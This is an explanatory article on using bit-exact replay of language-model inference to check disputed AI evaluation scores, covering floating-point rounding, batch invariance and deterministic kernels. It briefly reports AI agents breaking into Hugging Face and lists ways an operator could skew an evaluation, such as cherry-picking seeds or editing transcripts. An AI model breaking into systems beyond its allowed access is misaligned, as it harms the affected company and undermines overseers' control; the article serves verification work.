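# Bit-exact replay of AI model inference as a check on disputed evaluation results

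## What an exact re-run could settle in a disputed evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, grades the responses and reports a score. Developers use these scores when deciding whether to release a model, and states could one day agree to treaty limits that depend on them. Anyone disadvantaged by a score then has a reason to call it false.

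Bit-exact replay is one way to check a disputed result. The party that ran the evaluation (the operator) keeps a record of the run. Another party (the checker) repeats the computation from that record, and the two parties compare their outputs bit by bit, with no allowance for rounding. Much ordinary software passes this test without special effort, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, normally fail it even when nobody has cheated.

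Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Outside evaluators add specialised knowledge and a different perspective, but no law obliges developers to use them, and they work in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the biology-testing nonprofit SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

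After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. These would cover a good part of what a replay needs. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the access fell well short of the promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, though Anthropic said this did not accurately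 describe all of its discussions.

All of this assumes some trust between a company and an evaluator it agreed to admit. Rival states have less of that trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates unverified, self-reported evaluation results as providing very little confidence on their own, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems.

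### One evaluation run, from weights to score

A run begins when the operator loads the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, onto one or more GPUs (processors built for parallel arithmetic). The evaluation software puts a test question into a template to make the prompt. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From these the model computes logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely next tokens. The software uses a rule to pick one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

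The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. The alternative is to draw at random, giving token i the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature. Take two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely. As T approaches zero the higher-scoring token wins practically every time, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature zero". The random draws come from a generator whose whole sequence follows from a starting number, the seed.

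Inference has two phases, as *BlockLock* (2026) describes. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate values for each of them in a KV cache. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time and reads the cache instead of recomputing the whole history. Decode spends most of its time fetching weights and cached values from memory, as *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains. Servers therefore group many requests into a batch, so that one pass over the weights serves all of them. Batching complicates exact replay because the batch size varies, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names as the largest reason the same prompt returns different text.

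The finished text then goes to a grader. For multiple-choice questions, the grader is usually a short program that extracts the chosen letter and compares it with the answer key. Coding evaluations run the model's code against a test suite, and some evaluations use another language model as the grader. The score is the share of items that the grader marks correct.

### Hashes and commitments

An exact re-run doesn't help a checker who cannot tell whether the record is the original one. The usual remedy is a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string under a sound hash function. Publishing the hash of a model's weights therefore commits the operator to those weights without revealing them. If the operator hands over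 a file next year, anyone with access to it can recompute the hash and see whether it is the same file. If the data is small or guessable, the operator needs to mix in a long random number before hashing. A 1,000-item test, for example, has only 1,001 possible scores, so a rival could otherwise hash each of them and look for the match.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working example for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. Both load their material in encrypted form into a sealed-off region of a processor. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the weights, the test code and the dataset to a single published result. Both sides must still trust the hardware's maker. A commitment by itself establishes only what the operator had on the day of publication, which could be a forged transcript.

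### A disputed 62%

Suppose a model reportedly answered 620 of 1,000 test items correctly, a score of 62%. One state claims that the true score is 57% and that somebody inflated the result. In the simplest version of the charge, somebody changed 50 items from wrong to right.

Either the developer's state or the inspectors may be accused of producing a wrong result. If the test measures safety, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, a high score suits the developer's state, and a rival state will be suspicious if the developer's state ran the test itself. If the test measures hacking skill, a high score hurts the developer's state. That test may be run by an international inspectorate whose AI agents wrote the prompts, ran the model and graded the answers, and the developer's state may say that the agents made mistakes or that someone manipulated them.

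That last complaint would deserve to be taken seriously. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident delegated much of their analysis to AI agents because there was too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' outputs "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The comparison is loose, because analysing an incident is harder to specify than administering a fixed test.

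An operator who wanted to skew the result, up or down, could do it in any of these ways:

- edit the transcripts after the model has produced them;
- run another model under the tested model's name, or a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits;
- change the sampling, for example by raising the temperature;
- try many seeds and keep the one with the most convenient score;
- run the whole test several times and report only one of the runs;
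- prompt the model weakly, or withhold tools, so that a capable model looks incapable;
- tamper with the grader or the answer key.

Replay bears on these very unevenly (a weakly prompted run, for one, replays perfectly).

### How far honest choices move a score

Honest evaluators often get different scores from the same model, so an accusation is hard to settle by having somebody else run the test to see whether they also get 62%.

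The research organisation Epoch AI runs benchmarks independently of the developers. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with the prompts and temperatures that popular testing libraries use. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant on so few questions, and repeated runs of one unchanged implementation varied over a similar range.

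Tests of AI agents are more sensitive. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company hosting the model mattered most. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Much of that gap came from faults such as refused requests, cut-off answers and lower length limits than the host advertised. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, but does not in its ordinary published scores.

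Other settings can change a score even more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three plausible extraction rules to grade the same saved set of a model's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The scores were 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%. In another experiment, he gave a model the same five worked examples before each of 1,000 questions, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of the examples. Each experiment used a single small model, and some of the settings were plainly poor. Still, two competent teams could easily produce the five-point disagreement in the example by accident.

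In a separate comparison, however, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA-Diamond scores and those reported for any of eight leading models. For GPT-5, the reported score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. So scores can agree across organisations when the test is simple and well understood. But the standard errors in that comparison ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, and for a model at the upper end of that range, a five-point inflation would have passed the same statistical test. The comparison is decent evidence against gross exaggeration but provides little evidence about inflation of the size at issue here.

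### Comparing averages and comparing outputs

A checker can remove most of those differences by copying the operator's set-up exactly, and can then compare results in two ways. A statistical repeat runs the test again with fresh randomness and compares the average scores, while a bit-exact replay uses the original randomness and compares each of the 1,000 outputs with the corresponding original output.

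Chance limits what the statistical repeat can show. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on 500 prompts from a knowledge test in three machine configurations and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attributed the spread to random sampling. For the 1,000-item example, the standard error of one run on a fixed set of questions is at most √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. It is smaller if the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong. The checker can average ten repeats to remove most of the noise from their own score, but the original score still comes from a single run. The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so chance could account for a gap of about 3 points.

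Fifty altered items would therefore usually show up as a suspicious gap, but ten or twenty would not. Trying a modest number of seeds and reporting only the best score would also usually go unnoticed. With a standard error of 1.5 points, an operator who did this with 20 seeds could expect to gain nearly 3 points without altering any transcripts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, the noise in the models' answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs on the same questions average out the noise in the answers, but the disputed score comes from a single run. Even the figures above may overstate how well the method works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report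 standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, a gap of 5 points might not stand out from the noise. A gap that does stand out shows that something differed between the runs, but it doesn't identify any altered items.

Exact replay needs no allowance for chance. If the system really does reproduce its outputs, one edited transcript in 1,000 is visible, and the checker can point to it. Verma draws a similar distinction when he separates statistical reproducibility from bitwise replay, and he lists forensic audits among the uses for which only identical tokens will do. (He puts a third standard between them, under which the wording may change as long as the task result stays within a tolerance agreed beforehand.)

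An exact re-run can settle a dispute only if the system reproduces its outputs. Verma also tested the effect of prefix caching, a common way to speed up inference by reusing the KV cache when several prompts share an opening. He ran three models on five sets of 200 mathematics questions with greedy decoding, once with caching on and once with it off. Mean accuracy moved by less than one point for every model, so a checker comparing only averages would have missed that between 34% and 47% of the texts differed. Individual grades also changed, in both directions, on roughly 2 to 5% of items depending on the model.

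At these rates, one innocent setting would change 340 to 470 transcripts and about 20 to 50 grades on the 1,000-item test. A checker could not pick out fifty forged answers among those changes. A mismatch starts to count as evidence of tampering only when the operator and the checker have removed the ordinary causes of differing results.

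## Why identical requests give different outputs

Most innocent mismatches between a run and its replay start with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The hardware rounds as it calculates, so the sum of a list of numbers can depend on the order in which it adds them. A language model adds up a great many lists of numbers for every token it produces.

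### Rounding and the order of addition

Unlike addition in ordinary arithmetic, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the grouping of a sum can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1230 + 4 = 1234 to 1230, then loses the second 4 in the same way, so the total is 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

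Language models use binary number formats, in which the order of addition can change the result. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 7 bits of each number's fractional part, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.008, but adding 1 to either of them first gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same bits. More digits make such differences smaller and rarer but don't eliminate them. For example, the result of 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 depends on the order in both formats.

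Longer sums have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes shuffling a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them up after each shuffle. The true total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers.

Kernels that multiply BF16 matrices usually keep their running totals in FP32 and round to BF16 afterwards, according to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021). The rounding hides most of the differences caused by adding numbers in a different order. But when a total lies almost exactly halfway between two BF16 values, a difference in its last digit can change which way it rounds, which moves the result by a whole BF16 step.

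### From a rounding difference to a different text

Suppose the hardware rounds every sum to three significant figures. One candidate token's logit is 1230 + 4 + 4, a rival's is 1230, and the software breaks ties in the rival's favour. If the hardware adds from left to right, the two tokens tie at 1230 and the rival wins. If it adds the fours first, the first token wins by 1240 to 1230. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because it picks the token with the highest computed logit. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the text can be completely different.

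Near ties of this kind occur in real models. Yuan and colleagues show the token probabilities at a point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At most positions, one token leads by enough that rounding doesn't change which is chosen. But a long answer contains thousands of positions, and a single near tie can make two runs diverge. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write out long working before they answer and, as Yuan and colleagues found, the gap between their two leading tokens is often minimal.

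Rounding explains how a change in the order of addition can alter the model's output, but not why that order would change between two runs of the same program.

### The thread-order explanation

A GPU has many cores that work at the same time. According to a common explanation, they finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds each partial result as it arrives, so every run adds the numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation in which the scheduling of threads (the parallel strands of a GPU program) determines the order of a sum. The Thinking Machines article quotes and disputes their passage.

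A test that anyone with a GPU can run shows that parallel work and rounding are not enough to make outputs vary. It multiplies two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of random BF16 numbers, then repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and compares each result with the first. All of them match to the last bit, even though the cores work in parallel and the hardware rounds its results throughout.

When numbers are added in a random order, the cause is usually an atomic add, an operation that lets many cores add to the same place in memory. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but the order depends on which cores finish first. If 100 cores each add one number to a total this way, the total can change from run to run.

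Thinking Machines reports that a typical forward pass, the computation that turns a text into logits, contains no atomic adds. There are often enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. When cores must share a sum, programmers have ways to fix the order of addition with little loss of speed. Five cores might each add 20 of the 100 numbers, with a final step that adds the five partial totals in a set order. According to NVIDIA, the standard reduction in CUB, one of its software libraries, adds along a fixed tree by default and returns the same bits for the same input, launch settings and GPU, but a faster mode doesn't guarantee this.

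Some kernels do add numbers in an order that can vary between runs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point to the classic form of split-K, which divides each sum in a matrix multiplication among several cores and combines the pieces with atomic adds, in whatever order the cores finish. Autotuning, in which software times several candidate kernels on the local machine and keeps the fastest, can also make outputs vary. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical search on one GPU, it chose a different configuration for one of nine matrix shapes, because timing noise changed the ranking of nearly equal candidates. A checker therefore has to know which kernels ran. But thread order is a poor general explanation for varying answers from software that mostly avoids atomic adds.

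### How server load changes an answer

Thinking Machines instead explains the different outputs by distinguishing between two properties. A program has run-to-run determinism if exactly the same inputs, including the whole batch, give the same bits each time. It has batch invariance if the result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch or on the batch's size. Ordinary inference software usually has run-to-run determinism but not batch invariance.

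A short demonstration separates the effect of batch size from that of random thread order. The program multiplies a single row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, then multiplies a batch of 2,048 rows, beginning with that same row, by the same matrix. Mathematically, the first row of the second result should equal the first result, but the largest difference between them was 1,669.25. The inputs exaggerate the effect. Each output number is a sum of 4,096 positive and negative products, some as large as a million, and these mostly cancel, so rounding errors are large compared with what remains. The discrepancy is the same each time the script runs on the same machine, which would not happen if random thread order caused it.

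Batch size matters because a GPU is fast only while its cores are busy. A large batch has enough rows for each core to compute whole sums alone. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the library may switch to a kernel that splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. In the three-digit example, one core adding 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1230. If one core holds 1230 while another adds the fours, the total is 1240. Each procedure gives the same answer every time, but the answer changes when a different batch size makes the library switch procedures.

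The instructions that drive a GPU's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, can also make results depend on the batch. Instructions for different block sizes may add numbers in different orders, and the best block size depends on the batch. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use the tensor cores. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that the first element of a batched multiplication will be bitwise identical to the same product computed alone.

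On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user can neither see nor control. The server is deterministic in the sense that it would return exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but its outputs look random to any one user. This problem affects servers that run on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, as well as GPUs, because they also vary their batches.

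Identical requests can still give different outputs on an evaluator's private server, because test questions share batches and a batch can shrink as the shorter answers finish.

### One prompt, a thousand answers

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens per answer. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers.

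All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. The place of birth came next, and at token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72. The most common text appeared 78 times, so even with nobody cheating, a checker who replayed one of these answers under the same conditions would have had at most a 7.8% chance of an exact match.

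When the researchers replaced the ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because removing the dependence on batch size also eliminated the variation.

The figure of 80 texts comes from one prompt and one model, and other prompts can give much more consistent outputs. Verma ran a single prompt through the smaller Qwen3-8B in five batch arrangements. In his first sweep, the answer changed at token 58 when eight copies of the prompt shared a batch, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. When he repeated the sweep five times, the model produced the same text every time. His experiment shows that batching can change a greedy answer, but measuring how often this happens requires many prompts.

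### Accuracy across batch sizes and GPUs

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by testing four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on five mathematics and coding benchmarks. They ran each model on each benchmark with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

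The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The paper reports "up to 9% variation", which is the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, so the gap between the best and worst scores was larger. The scores below are for the same model on A100s alone, where only the number of GPUs and the batch size changed.

| GPUs | Batch size | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
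|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 16 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 32 | 36.7% | 43.3% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 8 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 53.3% | 43.3% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 32 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In BF16, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, depending on settings that most evaluators wouldn't think to report. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so MATH500, which has 500 problems, is a better guide to the disputed score of 62% on 1,000 items. Its best and worst BF16 scores differed by 3.2 points, so an accuser who found a five-point gap would have to allow for some innocent variation from such settings.

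Exact comparison shows far more variation than the averages do. Across the 12 set-ups in BF16, this model's answers to 99.6% of the MATH500 problems differed somewhere, first diverging at token 65 on average. The most consistent of the four models diverged on 77.6% of the problems. With FP32, the figure for the reasoning model fell to 5.8% and the first divergence came at token 1,826 on average, but a bit-exact check would still fail on those problems.

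Accuracy showed no clear trend with batch size, GPU count or GPU type, so a checker cannot correct a score by adding a point or two for a larger batch. Yuan and colleagues did find that the leading token's probability, a finer measure, tended to fluctuate somewhat more with small batches than with large ones, and somewhat more on A100s than on L40S cards. They didn't test models above 70 billion parameters or a wide range of GPUs, so the size of the effect on today's largest models is uncertain.

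The number of GPUs matters for much the same reason as the batch size. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, so some sums are computed in pieces on different chips. Each GPU produces one partial total for such a sum, so moving from two GPUs to four changes how the additions are grouped.

The type of GPU can affect the output because software libraries use different kernels for different chips. NVIDIA's tensor cores also add numbers differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA doesn't document how. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using NVIDIA's standard library and FP32 arithmetic. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three chips, though some pairs of chips matched on some of the multiplications, where the library used the same kernel for both.

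Outputs can also diverge for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In tests of Llama 3.2, the model's prompt template inserted the current date, so runs on different days used different prompts under the same label. This alone made the outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts, which could be mistaken for an effect of the hardware.

Software can change the order of addition on a single, unchanged GPU. Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two libraries that compute attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. On 256 mathematics problems with greedy decoding, the switch changed 52% of the outputs under a short length limit and 55% under a longer one. For two other models, it changed 39% and 43%. When he re-ran Qwen3-8B without switching libraries, only 0.86% of the outputs differed, and he didn't trace the cause of those differences. Even at that rate, an honest re-run of the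 1,000-item test would contain about nine altered transcripts.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Rounding differences can change the output more than in an ordinary model, because when two experts score almost equally for a token, a difference in the last digit can send the token to another expert with different weights. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by producing the same router scores every time.

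Some of these models also depend on other requests in a way that has nothing to do with rounding. Their designers cap the number of tokens that each expert will process in one batch, to keep the load on the hardware even. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), a paper about image models, sets the cap at

B = round(k × T × C / E)

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts the router picks for each token, E the total number of experts and C a setting that makes the cap looser or tighter. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and C = 1, each expert has room for 8 tokens. If the router sends 10 tokens to the same expert, two of them skip it and go on to the next layer without its contribution.

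In a mixture-of-experts model where each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, whether an expert processes a particular token can depend on what other people have asked. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) describes tokens from different inputs competing for places, which makes the model deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single sequence. Perfect arithmetic and a fixed batch size would not prevent this, because the content of the other requests determines which experts fill up. To replay one answer, a checker would also need the other requests in the batch, which on a commercial server may be strangers' private conversations.

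*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists routing and capacity limits among the reasons language-model inference is hard to reproduce. It is less clear how often capacity limits matter in practice. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its 1,000 answers became identical once the kernels were batch-invariant, so capacity limits cannot have been causing the differences in that experiment.

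Verma ran his repeated batch test on three more models. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model, produced two distinct texts, compared with one from Qwen3-8B. Of the two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8. These results hint that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive, but the models also differ in size and design, and Verma didn't record which experts processed the tokens. In his first sweep, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four texts and Qwen3-8B produced two, but this larger contrast disappeared when he repeated the test.

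## Kernels whose results do not depend on batch size

To make a kernel batch-invariant, programmers have to keep the order in which it adds up each request's numbers the same at every batch size. If they do this throughout a model, a checker with the same hardware and software can replay a disputed answer without rebuilding the batches it originally shared with other requests.

Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define the property formally. Let K(B) be a kernel's output for a batch B, and suppose the same request sits at position i in batch B and at position j in another batch B′. The kernel is batch-invariant if

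K(B)_i = K(B′)_j, bit for bit,

for every request and every pair of valid batches that contain it. This also rules out any effect of the request's place in the batch.

The order of addition may still depend on the request and the model. A kernel can use one procedure for rows of 4,096 numbers and another for rows of 8,192, because the model's design sets the row length, which doesn't change with server load.

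Many operations in a model need no changes because they treat each number separately, as doubling does, and so have no order of addition to change. Some CPU code handles most of an array with one kind of instruction and the leftover elements with another, so even these operations can vary, but Thinking Machines reports that PyTorch's do not. On a single GPU, the remaining operations are the three that contain reductions: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

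### RMSNorm

RMSNorm rescales the row of numbers that represents a token, which keeps their typical size steady from layer to layer. For a row x_1, …, x_n with learned weights w_1, …, w_n, it computes

y_i = w_i × x_i / √( (1/n) Σ_j x_j² + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum of squares is the only part that combines different numbers, so it is the only part where the order matters.

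The usual fast method gives each row to one core. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several rows in turn, and the order of operations within a row is the same whether the batch has 200 rows or 2,000. But a batch of four rows would leave nearly all of a large GPU's 100 or more cores idle, so fast kernels split each row of a small batch across several cores, which changes the order.

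The repaired version never splits a row. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, assigns each row its own block of threads, which processes the row 1,024 numbers at a time and keeps the running total in FP32. A row of 4,096 numbers always takes four steps. Small batches run more slowly than they could because some cores sit idle, but they still finish quickly.

A programmer could also satisfy the rule by splitting every row the same way at every batch size. This would help small batches, but large batches would do the extra work of combining partial totals for no benefit.

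### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes a batch of M rows, one for each token in it, and multiplies them by a weight matrix with K rows and N columns. Each of the M × N outputs is a sum of K products:

c_mn = Σ_k a_mk × b_kn

The model's design fixes K and N, while M changes with the batch.

A fast kernel divides the grid of outputs into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which computes every sum in that tile from start to finish. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output with tiles of 128 by 128, which makes only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. In such cases, libraries often split each sum among several cores (split-K). Even if split-K avoids atomic adds and combines the pieces in a set order, it makes results depend on batch size when the library uses it only for small batches.

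A related method called stream-K splits the sums at different points for different tiles to share the work more evenly. So even moving a request to another position in the same batch can change its result.

The kernel must also use the same tensor-core instruction for every batch size. Libraries normally switch instructions for small batches because an instruction built for 256 rows would waste seven-eighths of its work on a batch of 32.

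Thinking Machines removes the dependence on batch size by compiling one configuration of the kernel, with one tile size and one tensor-core instruction, and using it for every shape without splitting K. When the batch has too few rows to fill a tile, the kernel pads it with empty rows. Using a single configuration slows small batches, because the tensor cores spend time on padding and some cores have no tile to work on. It can also slow larger batches. If a GPU has 100 cores and the batch produces 101 tiles, 99 cores sit idle while one computes the last tile. Ordinary libraries reduce this waste by changing the tile size, which this kernel cannot do. The loss is usually tolerable in language models because N is large, so even a small batch produces a fair number of tiles.

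One configuration for everything is stricter than the rule requires. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, built an inference engine that chooses tile sizes separately for each layer, using K and N but never M. They also wrote a program that proves a kernel's batch invariance from its source code. For matrix multiplication, the proof compares a row in a large batch with the same row on its own:

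1. In both cases, the running totals start at zero.
2. The kernel goes through the K products in the same number of equal steps, in the same order.
3. At each step it uses the same part of the row and the same weights, so if the running totals matched before the step, they match after it.
4. The final totals therefore match.

The proof covers all batch sizes, whereas a test can only try some of them. However, the proof assumes that the compiler, which turns source code into GPU instructions, preserves the order and dependencies of the operations.

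Splitting a sum is also acceptable if the split never changes. vLLM does this for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. It divides one of their sums into eight fixed chunks and adds the chunk totals in a fixed order. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system that writes such choices, including the number of pieces in each split sum, into a contract that two different programs must follow.

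### Attention

Attention is the hardest of the three to repair. For each new token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with a key for every token so far, including the new one. The comparison with token j gives a score s_j, and the output is an average of the tokens' value vectors v_j, weighted by those scores:

output = Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Both sums run over the whole text, so they get longer as the text grows. The server may also process the same token either as part of a long prompt or during decode, when the keys and values of all the earlier tokens are already in the KV cache. For the 1,000th token, the order of addition has to be the same whether the cache holds 999 tokens or none.

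Some attention kernels process cached tokens separately from new ones, so the way they group additions depends on how many tokens are cached. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. The cached tokens take three blocks (32, 32 and 16) and the new ones take two (32 and 16). If the server had processed all 128 tokens at once, the kernel would have used four full blocks instead of five. The fix is to write the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that it processes one continuous list of 128 tokens in both cases.

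The other problem comes from splitting a single sum across cores. In ordinary decode, each request contributes only one new token at a time, so there may be few separate sums to distribute among the cores, while each sum may cover thousands of cached tokens. Fast kernels therefore use split-KV, which divides the cached tokens among several cores and then combines the partial results. They usually divide the tokens evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the GPU busy. A kernel might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces when the GPU is otherwise idle, but only two when other requests occupy most of the cores.

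| How the kernel splits 1,000 cached tokens | Idle GPU | Busy GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Number of splits depends on load | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 500, 500 |
| Every split holds 256 tokens, except the last | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

The repaired kernel in the second row fixes the size of each split and lets the number of splits grow with the text. Token 1,001 joins the last split without moving the earlier boundaries.

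To group the sum for a token the same way every time, a kernel needs to fix the size of each split rather than the number of splits. Suppose it always uses four equal splits. When the model generates token 1,000, the boundaries come after tokens 250, 500 and 750. If a checker later feeds the model a finished transcript of 1,200 tokens in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, the boundaries come after tokens 300, 600 and 900, so the kernel groups the sum for token 1,000 differently. With splits of 256 tokens, the boundaries before token 1,000 come after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

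Bao and colleagues found the original fault in a real kernel written by an AI agent. For long texts, the kernel sets the number of splits by dividing 528 by eight times the batch size and rounding up, to a maximum of 64. A request gets 64 splits when it runs alone, 17 in a batch of four and 5 in a batch of 16.

Fixed splits also constrain how a server reads long prompts. Servers often read them in chunks, so that one long prompt doesn't delay other requests, and put as many tokens as will fit into each chunk. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time and uses splits of 2,048. After the first prompt, the chunk has room for 2,192 tokens of the second, which is one full split and 144 tokens of the next. If the first prompt had been shorter, the second would have been cut at a different point. SGLang, the open-source serving program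 that LMSYS's article describes, avoids dividing a split in its deterministic mode by cutting prompts only at multiples of the split size. Here it would take only the first 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leave the rest for later.

Fixed-size splits can be slow for a short text on an idle GPU, because 300 tokens make only two splits no matter how many cores are free. On a busy GPU, the kernel may split sums that a single core could have handled, and then has to combine the results. Never splitting is simpler, but a request with a very long text may then take a long time even when the rest of the GPU is idle.

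Thinking Machines built its demonstration of these repairs on vLLM, and they are what made all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt match.

### Two attention kernels with the same order of addition

A developer can recover some of the lost speed by using different kernels for different loads, as long as they all add numbers in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two attention kernels designed this way.

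DeepSeek rejected split-KV because it would break batch invariance. Its first kernel keeps the attention computation for an entire sequence on one core, which is efficient as long as every core has a sequence to process. But if a GPU has 100 cores and the batch contains 110 sequences, the cores process the first 100 together, and then 90 of them sit idle while the others process the last 10. A second kernel speeds up this partly filled round by using several cores for each sequence. DeepSeek's engineers designed it to add the numbers in the same order as the first kernel, so both produce the same bits.

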